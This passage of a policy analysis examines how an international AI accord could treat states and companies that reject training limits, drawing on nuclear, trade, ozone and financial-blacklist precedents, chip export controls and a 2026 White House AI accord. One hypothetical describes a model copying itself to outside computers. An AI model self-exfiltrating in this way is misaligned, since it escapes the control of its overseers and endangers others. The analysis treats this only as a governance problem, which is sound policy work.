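Members of an accord can harm themselves by withholding safety knowledge. If a laboratory in a state that rejects the norms is about to release a model with a dangerous fault, and the members know how to fix it, keeping the fix secret protects nobody. An accord could avoid this by exempting safety knowledge from what rejecters forfeit. But a method for making a model obey its operators also makes it more useful to them, and a rejecter might ask for powerful techniques in the name of safety. The members would need to sort knowledge by its likely effect, since a new training method may help a racing laboratory a great deal, while a warning that a common safeguard has failed gives it little help.

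The MIRI team's proposal would forbid members and their citizens to fund, teach, publish or otherwise enable banned research anywhere in the world. A rule this broad could also prohibit help that prevents harm. A researcher who told a foreign laboratory how to contain a forbidden model might be enabling the project or preventing a disaster. With an exemption written in advance, the researcher would not have to guess whether giving that advice was allowed.

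The leaders may also have written the rules to suit themselves. Rubin's *Most-Favored-Nation Treatment and the Multilateral Trade Negotiations* (1981) recounts that developing countries made this complaint about world trade law. They argued that the industrial countries had set the terms when poorer ones had little or no voice, and that equal treatment could not make up for the effects of colonial rule. A training ceiling invites a similar complaint, because countries that trained large models before it took effect keep what they learned, while those that had not must stay behind.

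Where that complaint is justified, it weakens the case for forfeiture, since even Rawls applied fair play only to just arrangements. Some objectors may be insincere, however, and the members could test this by offering equal inspections, a vote on future limits and help with costs. The MIRI team proposes technical assistance for poorer countries and wants the founding members to take on most of the early monitoring. A government that still refuses after winning such terms probably objects to the limit itself. The case is harder if the members believe that only an unequal limit will prevent a catastrophe. They might then be right to keep the limit, but they would have a duty to compensate those who lose by it and little right to punish them for complaining.

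Permanent exclusion gives a government no reason to change course. Defenders of permanence can answer that a longer penalty deters more states beforehand. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, losing a benefit worth 1 a year amounts to a total loss of 10 if the exclusion is permanent and about 4.1 if it lasts five years. But the threat is hard to believe, because everyone knows in advance that if a new government offered to stop racing, the members would be safer with it inside the accord. The MIRI team itself recommends keeping membership open to any state that wishes to join.

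The objection from honesty is more awkward. A state that announces its refusal loses the benefits at once, while a state that lies keeps them until inspectors catch it. Suppose exclusion costs the open rejecter 12. If the secret cheat has a 50% chance of getting caught and then suffers the same exclusion, its average loss is only 6. Leaving aside any action to stop the project itself, the members must make the penalty for a caught cheat at least

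loss from exclusion / chance of detection

or deceit will be cheaper than candour. Here that comes to 24. If the chance of detection were 25%, it would come to 48, which may be more than the members have to take away.

When detection is poor, members would have to treat open rejecters more leniently to keep the balance, perhaps by letting a state return sooner if it gives notice and admits observers. But the open rejecter's loss must still exceed its gain from breaking the norm. If the gain is 10, members can reduce the loss from 12 to 11 but not to 6. Better inspection helps because it lets members punish open refusal without encouraging states to hide it.

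### The American nuclear assurance of 2010

In April 2010, the United States promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that belong to the NPT and comply with their non-proliferation obligations. The treaty had been in force for forty years by then, so the promise was a later commitment made only to states that kept an earlier one.

The American government had given such assurances in 1978 and 1995, but they left out states allied with a nuclear power. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Review Shifts Threat Focus*, most people took that exception to mean the Soviet Union's allies in the Warsaw Pact. The 2010 version emphasized whether a state met its obligations, and it covered the vast majority of the world's countries. The Arms Control Association's *Obama's NPR* explains that the 2010 assurance applied even if a qualifying state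 attacked with chemical or biological weapons. That article presents the change as a larger security benefit for good-faith members that could make it easier for them to accept a stronger treaty.

This is a mild form of forfeiture. The United States did not take away anything North Korea already had, and it gave up almost nothing by leaving North Korea out. A government can also make this kind of promise to some countries and not others, which it cannot do with a limit on its own AI training. A similar clause in an AI accord might commit members not to launch cyberattacks on the data centres of any state that observes the limits.

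The 2010 review did not specify who would judge whether a state was complying, as The Foreign Service Journal (2010) pointed out. This is the weak point, because a state that both gives the promise and judges compliance can withdraw its protection by changing its opinion. Neither China nor the United States would have much reason to value an AI assurance that depended on the other's finding of compliance. A finding by the accord's inspectors would be worth more to both.

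The assurance outlasted the administration that gave it. The Arms Control Association notes that the 2018 review repeated it in nearly the same words. The assurance has been less successful at influencing the states it excludes. North Korea tested nuclear weapons again in 2013, 2016 and 2017. Withholding one promise was never likely to outweigh North Korea's other considerations, and a state without the promise may even see more need for its own deterrent.

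### The trade codes of 1979

The trade codes are a closer test, because the excluded countries lost money and some of them fought back. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), signed in 1947, required each member to give every other member any trade advantage it gave to one country, a rule called unconditional most-favoured-nation treatment. The Tokyo Round of talks, which ended in 1979, produced six codes on trade barriers other than tariffs. Rubin explains that only countries that signed a code had a full right to its benefits.

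Rubin attributes the change to the codes' subject matter. The codes covered subsidies, government purchasing and other domestic policies, which not every GATT member would let foreigners examine. An AI accord with inspections would face the same reluctance.

The clearest example of a withheld benefit came from the Subsidies Code. A countervailing duty is an extra import tax that offsets a foreign subsidy. Before 1980, the United States could impose one on dutiable goods without showing that the imports had harmed an American industry. In exchange for stronger rules on subsidies, it agreed to show injury first, but only for imports from countries that signed the code or accepted equivalent obligations. American officials then had to prove injury before imposing the duty on subsidised French exports, but Mexican exports lacked this protection because Mexico had not signed.

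In May 1980, the American government decided that developing countries that signed would get the injury test only if they also promised to phase out their export subsidies and adopt no new ones. GAO's *Benefits Of International Agreement On Trade-Distorting Subsidies Not Yet Realized* (1983), by the auditors who work for the US Congress, found that this policy had apparently discouraged some countries from signing. Only eight of the thirty governments that had signed by July 1983 were from developing countries. The auditors also found that the government had applied the policy inconsistently and that some countries could not keep their promises. They still thought the policy might have slowed the spread of harmful subsidies.

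India accepted the code on 11 July 1980, the same day that the United States put an 18% duty on Indian industrial fasteners without an injury finding. When the code took effect for India in August, the United States declined to apply it between the two countries. In a letter that GATT circulated as *Imposition of Countervailing Duty Without Injury Criterion/Industrial Fasteners Imported from India* (1980), India argued that under the code, developing countries had only to "endeavour" to make commitments on subsidies, and that the United States was therefore demanding a concession that the text did not require.

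India also claimed that it would have been entitled to the injury test without signing, because the older GATT rule was unconditional. It relied partly on GATT's *Action by the Contracting Parties on the Multilateral Trade Negotiations* (1979), a decision that addressed the existing rights of countries outside the new codes. The argument shows that the order of commitments matters, because a later agreement cannot make an existing unconditional right conditional without the consent of the states that hold it. An AI accord can therefore set conditions more freely on benefits it creates itself, such as time on a new computing cluster, than on ordinary trade that older treaties already protect.

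According to India's account in another GATT document, American buyers cancelled substantial orders, and the uncertainty also hurt India's other exports. GATT set up a panel in November 1980, but the panel never ruled. India ended the case in September 1981 after private talks with the United States, according to a GATT notice of the same title (1981). But the minutes of a later GATT committee meeting include India's complaint that it still lacked the injury test for fasteners as a whole.

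The United States excluded a country that had accepted the common rules, to obtain more than those rules required, and this turned a dispute about subsidies into one about American good faith. The members of an AI accord would avoid the same mistake if they published the conditions for each benefit beforehand and gave that benefit to every state that met them.

Supporters of such a rule can also have unstated commercial motives. The American aircraft industry wanted to deny the new zero tariff to non-signatories of a separate aircraft agreement, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Private Advisory Committee Reports on the Tokyo Round of Multilateral Trade Negotiations* (1979). The industry had a fair point about reciprocity, but it also stood to face fewer foreign competitors. AI companies would have the same mixed reasons to support a ban on rival services from outside an accord.

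Under other parts of the American scheme, benefits depended on conduct as well as signatures. Rubin writes that the law on government purchasing allowed benefits for a country that had not signed but in practice opened its own purchasing to American firms. The law also extended them to the least developed countries, although these had little to sell. Congress wanted the government to use the exception for reciprocating countries sparingly, so that states would still have a reason to sign.

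American law allowed for a major industrial country staying out of a code. According to the text CustomsMobile reproduces, the President could still accept the code if he found that the missing country was not essential to its operation and one of three further conditions held. One condition was that he could deny that country the benefits and had taken steps to do so. A limit on AI training might not meet the first requirement if the missing country is the United States or China, and withholding benefits from that country does not make the limit effective.

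Trade negotiators eventually tied the subsidy rules to the rest of the trading system. The agreement that replaced the Subsidies Code in 1995 binds every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), so a country can no longer refuse those rules and keep the system's other benefits. American law still grants the injury test to WTO members and to countries with substantially equivalent obligations, according to the version on congress.wiki. Bundling works if the whole package is too valuable to refuse, but an AI accord that offered little besides limits would lack the benefits needed to make it so.

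### Three hypothetical states

The members could choose among four rules for a state that rejects their norms: include it fully, exclude it until it complies, exclude it permanently, or admit it if it gives something up in return. No single rule works best for every kind of state.

| Rule | A critic that stays within the limits | A rejecter that needs a safety fix | A rejecter that has taken the lead and wants to join |
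|---|---|---|---|
| Full inclusion | Reasonable, if inspectors can confirm its restraint | Reduces the danger fastest, but makes racing less risky | Rewards refusal and protects the lead |
| Exclusion until compliance | Ends as soon as inspectors confirm its restraint | Leaves the danger in place while the two sides argue | Admits the state once it stops, with its lead intact |
| Permanent exclusion | Punishes an opinion | Endangers the members as well | Leaves the most capable system uninspected |
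| Entry at a price | Nothing to charge for beyond a share of inspection costs | Worth requesting, but not worth a long delay | Best, if a workable price exists |

The first state, Arland, calls the training limit a fraud at every international meeting but has never exceeded it. The members already have the restraint they wanted, and taking away Arland's benefits would punish it only for speaking. But Arland is a non-party and need not admit inspectors, so its restraint may be a bluff. The American purchasing law suggests a solution. The members could give Arland the same access to chips as a party if it opens its data centres to the same checks, whether or not it signs. They might reserve a vote on future limits for full members, which would leave some reason to sign without making a government praise a rule it dislikes.

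Borland has broken the limit and intends to continue. Its main laboratory finds that a new model is copying itself to outside computers, and the members have a method that would stop it. Permanently excluding Borland would be reckless in this case, and the members could hardly carry out a threat to let the model spread, because it could reach their computers too. Borland's government knows this and may rely on it. More countries may join the race if they can always count on the members' help in an emergency.

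Whether that worry should prevail depends on how much the fix reduces the chance of disaster and how many more states start projects because they expect to receive it. Suppose that, without the fix, a project like Borland's has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and that half of the states that expect no help start one. The overall risk is 0.5 × 10%, or 5%. If the fix cuts the chance of disaster to 2% but the prospect of getting it raises the share of states that start to 70%, the risk is 0.7 × 2%, or 1.4%, so sharing is much safer. If the fix cuts the chance only to 8%, the risk rises to 5.6%, and sharing does slightly more harm than good. With these figures, sharing is justified only if the fix brings the chance of disaster below about 7.1%.

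That calculation applies to a policy announced in advance. Once Borland's model is spreading, any encouragement from the policy has already had its effect, and even a weak fix is worth sending. The members should therefore send it at once and ask for something in return that does not delay it, such as a visit by engineers who can confirm that the repair worked. They could still refuse to supply Borland with chips throughout, since helping a laboratory contain one model does not commit them to supplying the next.

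Corland is the hardest case. It ignored the limit for three years, built a more capable system than any member has, and now offers to join. It wants the limit to apply to everyone from today. Including it fully would encourage other governments to ignore the limit and join later. Excluding it until it complies is hardly better, because Corland can comply from now on and keep its lead. Excluding it permanently would leave the world's most capable system outside the inspections, and Corland would have no reason to stop improving it.

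A penalty for joining late might work, but only within a certain range. Suppose membership is worth 4 a year for five years, and Corland's lead is worth 15 over the same period. Complying throughout would have earned Corland 20. Refusing for three years and then joining for two earns it 15 + 8 = 23, minus the penalty. The penalty must exceed 3, or Corland would have gained by waiting. It must also be below the 8 that Corland gains by joining, or Corland will stay out.

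If the lead is worth 25, the price of entry would have to be above 13 to make the delay unprofitable, but Corland would pay no more than 8. Now suppose the members have also imposed losses of 3 a year on Corland while it stays outside the accord. Its three years of refusal then yield 25 − 9 = 16, and joining for the last two years adds 8, for a total of 24 before the price. Any price above 4 now makes the delay unprofitable, and Corland would pay up to 14, because joining also spares it 6 in losses. A price of entry can therefore depend on earlier exclusion to work, which is a better reason to exclude Corland at the start than any wish to see it suffer.

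The form of Corland's compensation also matters. Cash would compensate the members but leave Corland's lead untouched. A promise to delete the new model would be hard to check, because Corland could keep a copy on a few disks. Surrendering chips to supervised data centres is easier to verify and directly slows further work. The members could also make Corland wait before it gets a vote on the limits, so that it cannot use its lead to rewrite them. They would have a weaker case for demanding compensation for the safety Corland enjoyed while they held back, since it never asked for that safety and could not have declined it.

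## Withholding chips, trade and market access from states outside the accord

Exclusion can influence a government only if the members control something that government needs. In AI, the main candidates are advanced chips, which few companies can make, and access to the members' markets. The MIRI draft treaty relies mostly on chips, while *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) relies mostly on market access. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes withholding cloud computing and AI software as well as chips.

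| Proposal | Who decides | What outsiders lose | How a state regains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | A new agency, under a council of fifteen that votes by majority | AI chips, the machines that make them, and the right to run large clusters | By becoming a party, though no article covers joining late or returning |
| Trager and colleagues | A new International AI Organization certifies countries, and importing states enforce its findings | Export sales of goods that depend on their AI | By meeting the standards and obtaining a certificate |
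| O'Keefe | Members negotiate the standards, and experts and other members evaluate compliance | Frontier chips, cloud computing and AI models | By accepting all the commitments, though he describes no procedure for readmission |

Article I of the MIRI draft treaty lets only parties own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article VI sets a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties, which means that officials refuse an export license unless there is an unusual reason to grant it. Chip sales between parties have a presumption of approval, but before even a party can buy chipmaking equipment, the agency must assess the risk that the buyer will divert it or leave the treaty. This caution makes sense because a departing member with its own factory could keep making chips.

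Article VI covers more than AI hardware. The agency must also authorise and track sales to non-parties of any other chips made on a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. Phones, laptops and many cars contain such chips. The article does not mention finished products, so the agency might not control their sale. If it did, exclusion would affect a country's whole economy.

The draft treaty is less clear about how exclusion ends. A party that takes forcible action against a project must publish the conditions under which it will stop, but the draft requires nothing similar for the ban on chip sales. A state that left and then changed its mind would depend on the parties' goodwill.

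Voting rules also affect who could be excluded. No country has a veto in the MIRI draft treaty's council, so the others could outvote the United States or China. The council that Scher and colleagues propose would at first have only those two members, and neither could outvote the other, so in practice it could exclude only third countries. Scher and colleagues expect export controls to be the first response to outsiders, followed by diplomacy and economic sanctions. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would also restrict non-parties' access to raw materials for the AI supply chain. It thinks inducements would usually be enough, because most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both.

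### Certifying countries and sharing benefits

Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, the International AI Organization would certify a country's regulation of AI and leave that country's regulators to oversee individual companies. Companies in an uncertified country would lose their export markets whether or not they were careful, which would give careful companies a reason to press their government for better rules. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so a military project could continue without affecting the country's certificate.

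GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* names the international bodies for aviation and shipping among its models. As part of aviation certification, the US Federal Aviation Administration rates other countries' safety oversight. After it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing routes to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico repaired its oversight and the agency restored the rating in September 2023.

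*International Governance of Civilian AI* suggests that states ban imports of goods whose supply chains "embody AI" from uncertified jurisdictions. This would be harder to enforce at the border than airline certification, because a customs officer can look up an airline's country but cannot tell by inspecting a chair whether an uncertified model helped design it. The ban would probably work best for AI services sold directly to customers. It would also need an exception from world trade law, such as the one for security interests.

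Under O'Keefe's proposal, members would commit to regulating their most capable AI systems, sharing the benefits of safe ones, and stopping non-members from undermining those two efforts. He wants poorer countries to help design the benefits, which might include subsidised access to models, computing capacity or cash. He also warns that a country could take shared chips or model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI system) and then defect. Giving countries access to a model hosted elsewhere avoids most of that problem, but it leaves them dependent on a host that could switch it off, which a poorer country may reasonably want to avoid.

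### The trade bans in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 4 required the parties to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties from 1990, and a later amendment banned exports to them from 1993. The parties also agreed to stop importing refrigerators, car air conditioners and other products containing CFCs from non-parties.

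Article 4(8) allowed the parties to trade normally with a non-party if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the limits and the trade rules, and it had submitted data to prove this. The parties granted Colombia this exception in 1992. An AI accord could copy the clause almost directly for a state like the hypothetical Arland, which observes the training limit but will not sign.

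By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol. Scott Barrett, who has written on self-enforcing treaties, gives the trade restrictions much of the credit. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing a larger market. South Korea, a large exporter of refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. Members also had their own reason to enforce the bans, which stopped CFC production from moving to countries without limits.

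The parties also offered incentives alongside the trade bans. Developing countries with low consumption had ten extra years to comply. India and China held out for financial help, and in 1990 the parties created a fund of $160 million for its first three years, to rise by $80 million if those two joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes for CFCs, which made the limits cheaper to accept. Nobody can say how many countries would have joined under the trade bans alone. An AI accord that halted frontier training would have no comparable substitute to offer, although it could allow narrower systems for medicine or driving.

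The protocol's drafters also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals. In 1993 the parties decided this was not feasible. Trager and colleagues' import ban would face the same difficulty with every product that AI helped to make.

### How large a penalty has to be

The economist William Nordhaus estimated the effect of such penalties in *Climate Clubs* (2015). His model divides the world into fifteen regions. Each can join a club whose members charge at least a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions, or stay out and face a uniform tariff on everything it sells to members. He tried minimum prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%.

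Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2% brought in all of them. At $50, it took a tariff of roughly 5% to bring in nearly all. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not sustain a broad coalition.

By a rough calculation, the penalty stops working because the cost of cutting emissions grows faster than the penalty. That cost rises approximately with the square of the carbon price, because countries make the cheapest cuts first, so a price of $100 costs a region about sixteen times as much as a price of $25. Raising the tariff from 2% to 10% makes the penalty at most about five times as large.

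If AI commitments work the same way, modest exclusion might persuade many governments to report accidents or test models before release. It would do little to make them accept a halt to frontier training, because they would have to give up much more. That favours starting with the less demanding duties, although a government that believes superintelligence is close may think there is no time for this.

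Nordhaus also assumed that the excluded regions would not retaliate, because countries would first amend trade law to permit the tariff. Without retaliation, members bear little of the cost of punishing outsiders. In practice, a large country can respond with its own restrictions.

### Blacklists in finance

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. In June 2000 it listed fifteen countries and territories as "non-cooperative", including Russia and Israel, and over the next year it added eight more. Israel passed a law against money laundering within six weeks and left the list in 2002. By October 2006, all twenty-three had satisfied the task force and left the list.

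The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) now keeps two lists. A country on the "grey list" has committed to fix its weaknesses by agreed dates and accepts closer monitoring while it does so, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026). The separate "black list" identifies high-risk countries and calls for stricter checks or countermeasures, according to the Basel Institute on Governance. In June 2026, members added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the grey list and removed Namibia and Algeria, according to the U.S. Treasury. Frequent removals give the countries still listed reason to believe that they can get off the list too.

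The task force cannot fine anyone, but banks respond to its findings by changing how they treat customers from a listed country, which makes them its unofficial enforcers, according to FACT Coalition's *What to Know About the U.S. FATF Evaluation, and Why It Matters*. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing, the milder listing for countries that are cooperating, reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its annual output.

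At the same plenary, the task force changed its standards so that sanctions against terrorism would not block humanitarian supplies (FATF (2026)). An AI accord's exemption for safety knowledge could work the same way.

Powerful countries have fared better than weak ones. In 2016, evaluators rated the United States non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership, but the task force never listed it. Russia's FATF membership has been suspended since February 2023, but by late 2025 Ukraine had still not persuaded the task force to blacklist Russia. North Korea and Iran have been on the blacklist for years. The lists seem to work best on countries that need foreign banks and have no influential friends. There is also better evidence that the lists get governments to pass laws than that they reduce crime.

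In *The Pope and Anthropic agree*, Wagman (2026) proposes this system as a model for AI. She chaired the task force's risk group and ran Israel's anti-money-laundering agency. She objects to the nuclear model because private companies develop advanced AI on commercial infrastructure, whereas states ran the nuclear weapons programmes. Under her proposal, independent panels would assess both governments and companies. Those that complied would gain trust, market access and cooperation, while the rest would face "escalating costs". She considers an understanding between the United States and China essential, but wants a wider group such as the G20 to enforce the standards.

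In September, after Amodei's call for a slowdown, Wagman (2026) considered how two rivals could reach an agreement without trusting each other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, she proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or unusual growth in computing. If a sign appeared faster than safeguards could keep up, both sides would slow or pause specified work. She accepts that verification would be imperfect, and aims only to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that each side is better off complying.

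David Sacks, the Trump adviser, rejected that premise the same week. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said of China (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). The research on monitoring suggests he is too pessimistic about verifying what happens in large data centres.

A better objection to the financial model is that chip companies have less reason than banks to enforce it. A bank avoids a blacklisted country partly because it fears fines and the loss of its American business. A chip company that refuses a large customer mainly loses revenue, so governments would have to police its sales much more closely.

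### Which states sanctions deter

Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the poor record of sanctions against nuclear programmes understates their effect, because the states that sanctions deter never start a programme and so never appear in the record. Suppose twenty governments consider building a bomb, seventeen give up because they fear sanctions, and three go ahead. Historians then see only the three countries that kept building under sanctions, and count three failures.

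In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made American sanctions against nuclear programmes more automatic and therefore more credible. Using data on countries from 1950 to 2000, Miller found that states with closer economic and security ties to the United States became less likely to begin a programme after that. He also studied South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on American protection and gave up their weapons work under American pressure. The governments that went ahead were mostly isolated and had little to lose, and sanctions rarely stopped their programmes once they were under way.

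For AI, this implies that members should announce exclusion before a country builds a large training programme, and that exclusion will work mainly on countries that depend on the members. The United States and China already have large programmes, so it is too late to deter them from starting, but it may not be too late for many other countries. Unlike nuclear programmes, AI programmes earn money early and have civilian uses from the beginning, so a government would give up more by stopping.

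A state may stop complying with an agreement if it loses the benefits it was promised, as Iran did. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) recounts how UN sanctions and negotiations led to the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted nuclear limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Iran kept to the limits at first and then began to exceed them. A government considering giving up an AI programme for access to chips would have to ask whether the next American president would honour the bargain.

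The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a useful way to restore penalties. Any of the main participants could report a serious breach to the Security Council, and UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. No permanent member could therefore use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this procedure in August 2025 and regarded the sanctions as back in force a month later. Russia and China disputed the move's validity, so even an automatic penalty did not secure every state's cooperation.

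### India's nuclear waiver

India never joined the NPT, which it considered discriminatory because the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Several supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls. From 1992, the group required most buyers to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites, which India refused. India tested weapons again in May 1998.

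On 6 September 2008, the group's forty-five members agreed by consensus to let India buy nuclear fuel and reactors anyway. The United States had pushed for the exception, partly because it wanted India as a partner against a rising China. In return, India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, put fourteen of its twenty-two reactors under international inspection, tighten its export controls and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. India kept its weapons and could continue making more.

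Critics of the decision argued that it rewarded India for rejecting the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other countries had renounced nuclear weapons partly to obtain this trade, and India now had both the weapons and the trade. Imported fuel for its power stations could also free its scarce domestic uranium for bombs. Pakistan asked for a similar deal and did not get one, but China agreed to build it two more reactors without a waiver, claiming that an older agreement covered them.

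Defenders replied that thirty-four years of exclusion had not disarmed India and showed no sign of doing so, and that India had learned to build its own reactors. The waiver gave inspectors access to facilities that would otherwise have stayed closed, and it committed India, which had a fairly good record on exports, to the group's rules. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, supported the waiver because it brought India closer to the non-proliferation system.

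The later evidence is mixed. India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, and it placed the promised reactors under inspection. Its arsenal grew from an estimated 60 or 70 warheads in 2008 to about 180 in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. But Pakistan's arsenal grew by a similar number without a waiver, so rivalry between the two countries may explain most of the increase. No member left the NPT to copy India in the decade after the waiver, although few could have waited as long for one.

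The suppliers probably asked for too little in return for the exception. They gave up their strongest means of pressure without obtaining a limit on the production of bomb material, the activity they most wanted to stop. The Montreal Protocol's exception was stricter, since a non-party had to observe every limit before it could trade. An AI deal like India's would let a country receive chips for its commercial data centres if it opened them to inspectors, while its military ones stayed closed. The country could then move the chips it already owned to the military sites.

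### Whether chips give the members similar leverage

One advantage of restricting chips, rather than CFCs or uranium, is that far fewer companies can make them. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90% of the chip supply chain's value. But the American government uses this control mainly to stay ahead of China, and it has repeatedly changed the terms.

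The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted the world into three tiers. It placed few restrictions on close allies, capped the number of chips most countries could receive, and denied them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for keeping some form of tiers, treating partners such as India and Poland better, and using chips as leverage with countries that lean towards neither side.

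In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue, and the Commerce Department has since licensed sales. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. According to the Associated Press, US export controls still barred China from the most advanced chips in September 2026.

None of these changes depended on China's conduct on AI safety, so the controls do not yet penalize a country for rejecting a norm. They also leave less leverage for such a penalty, because threatening to withhold the best chips has little effect on a country that already cannot buy them. Offering to restore access might have more effect, but it would strengthen the rival that the controls are meant to hold back.

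Some analysts would keep chips out of the safety talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the dialogue to exchange technical practices and leave out export controls. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) similarly argues for keeping the dialogue separate from economic rivalry, and describes a fear in Beijing that safety will become another reason for restrictions. Separation may help the two governments talk, but it would also prevent them from trading access to chips for restraint.

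China is building its own supply of AI chips. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had also brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

How much this weakens exclusion depends on the limit the members want to enforce. Suppose China had only Huawei's 200,000 chips, each half as fast as an H100. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take about seven hours, so export controls could not keep China below the MIRI ceiling. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than nine months. A shortage of chips can therefore slow work on the largest systems, though China has many more chips than this example assumes.

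China can also retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers use in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment, and later suspended some of the restrictions as part of a truce with the United States. It has also at times turned down American chips, as when its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American rules.

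The MIRI proposals include China from the start to avoid this problem. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks it would be "virtually impossible" for an outside country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware if China, the United States and their allies were all members. O'Keefe built his club around democracies, but he concedes that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken it unless China joined.

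Denial would take effect slowly against a smaller country. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects outsiders' chips to wear out and become obsolete. Suppose a non-party owns 10,000 H100s and loses 10% of them each year. After ten years it still has about 3,500, enough to pass the MIRI ceiling in just over eight days. Better algorithms could more than make up for the losses. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. The country's algorithms would need to become only 11% more efficient each year to offset the loss of 10% of its chips. It would probably progress more slowly alone than the whole field has, but the members could not rely on its chips wearing out and would have to bargain over the ones it already had.

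An excluded country may also find another supplier. On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). The United States is not a member. If an American-led club cut off a country for rejecting a training limit, China might offer that country chips or computing time, provided China had enough to spare. American suppliers could do the same for a country excluded by a Chinese-led club.

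## Companies that refuse to join

A company is less able than a state to refuse an accord, because it is subject to the laws of at least one government. That government can fine it, block a model or require it to admit inspectors, whether or not the company has agreed to anything. A company that turns down a voluntary accord therefore remains free not to follow its terms only as long as its government doesn't make them mandatory.

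American law cannot force a laboratory in Beijing to admit inspectors, although it can keep the laboratory's products out of the American market. A government that shares a company's view of the norm may also be unwilling to compel it, and the Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments to legal requirements.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of control:

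1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevents them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

A former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases of American companies, compared the accord with the committee's own agreements. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord reads "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. The negotiator argued in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that nobody can prove a company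 has breached a commitment worded with "believe" and "should". The companies use the firmer "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and set standards.

The White House AI accord states that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The signatories named no one to judge whether they keep that promise and no penalty if they don't. Nautilus reported that Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies could define safety for themselves without facing consequences. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, noted that the accord leaves terms such as "robust internal controls" undefined. The accord also provides for no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could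 both report success after very different tests.

Arguing the signatories' case, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called it a significant step that the leaders of every major American laboratory had committed to several layers of review, and thought it should give people more confidence in the technology. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also considered the commitment a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that left questions open.

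A weak text can also attract signatories that would refuse a strict one. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had argued earlier that month that each company was responsible for its own products and should hold back any it was unsure about, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. He could sign the accord without changing his mind because it does not limit the speed of development. If it did, it would probably have had fewer than six signatures.

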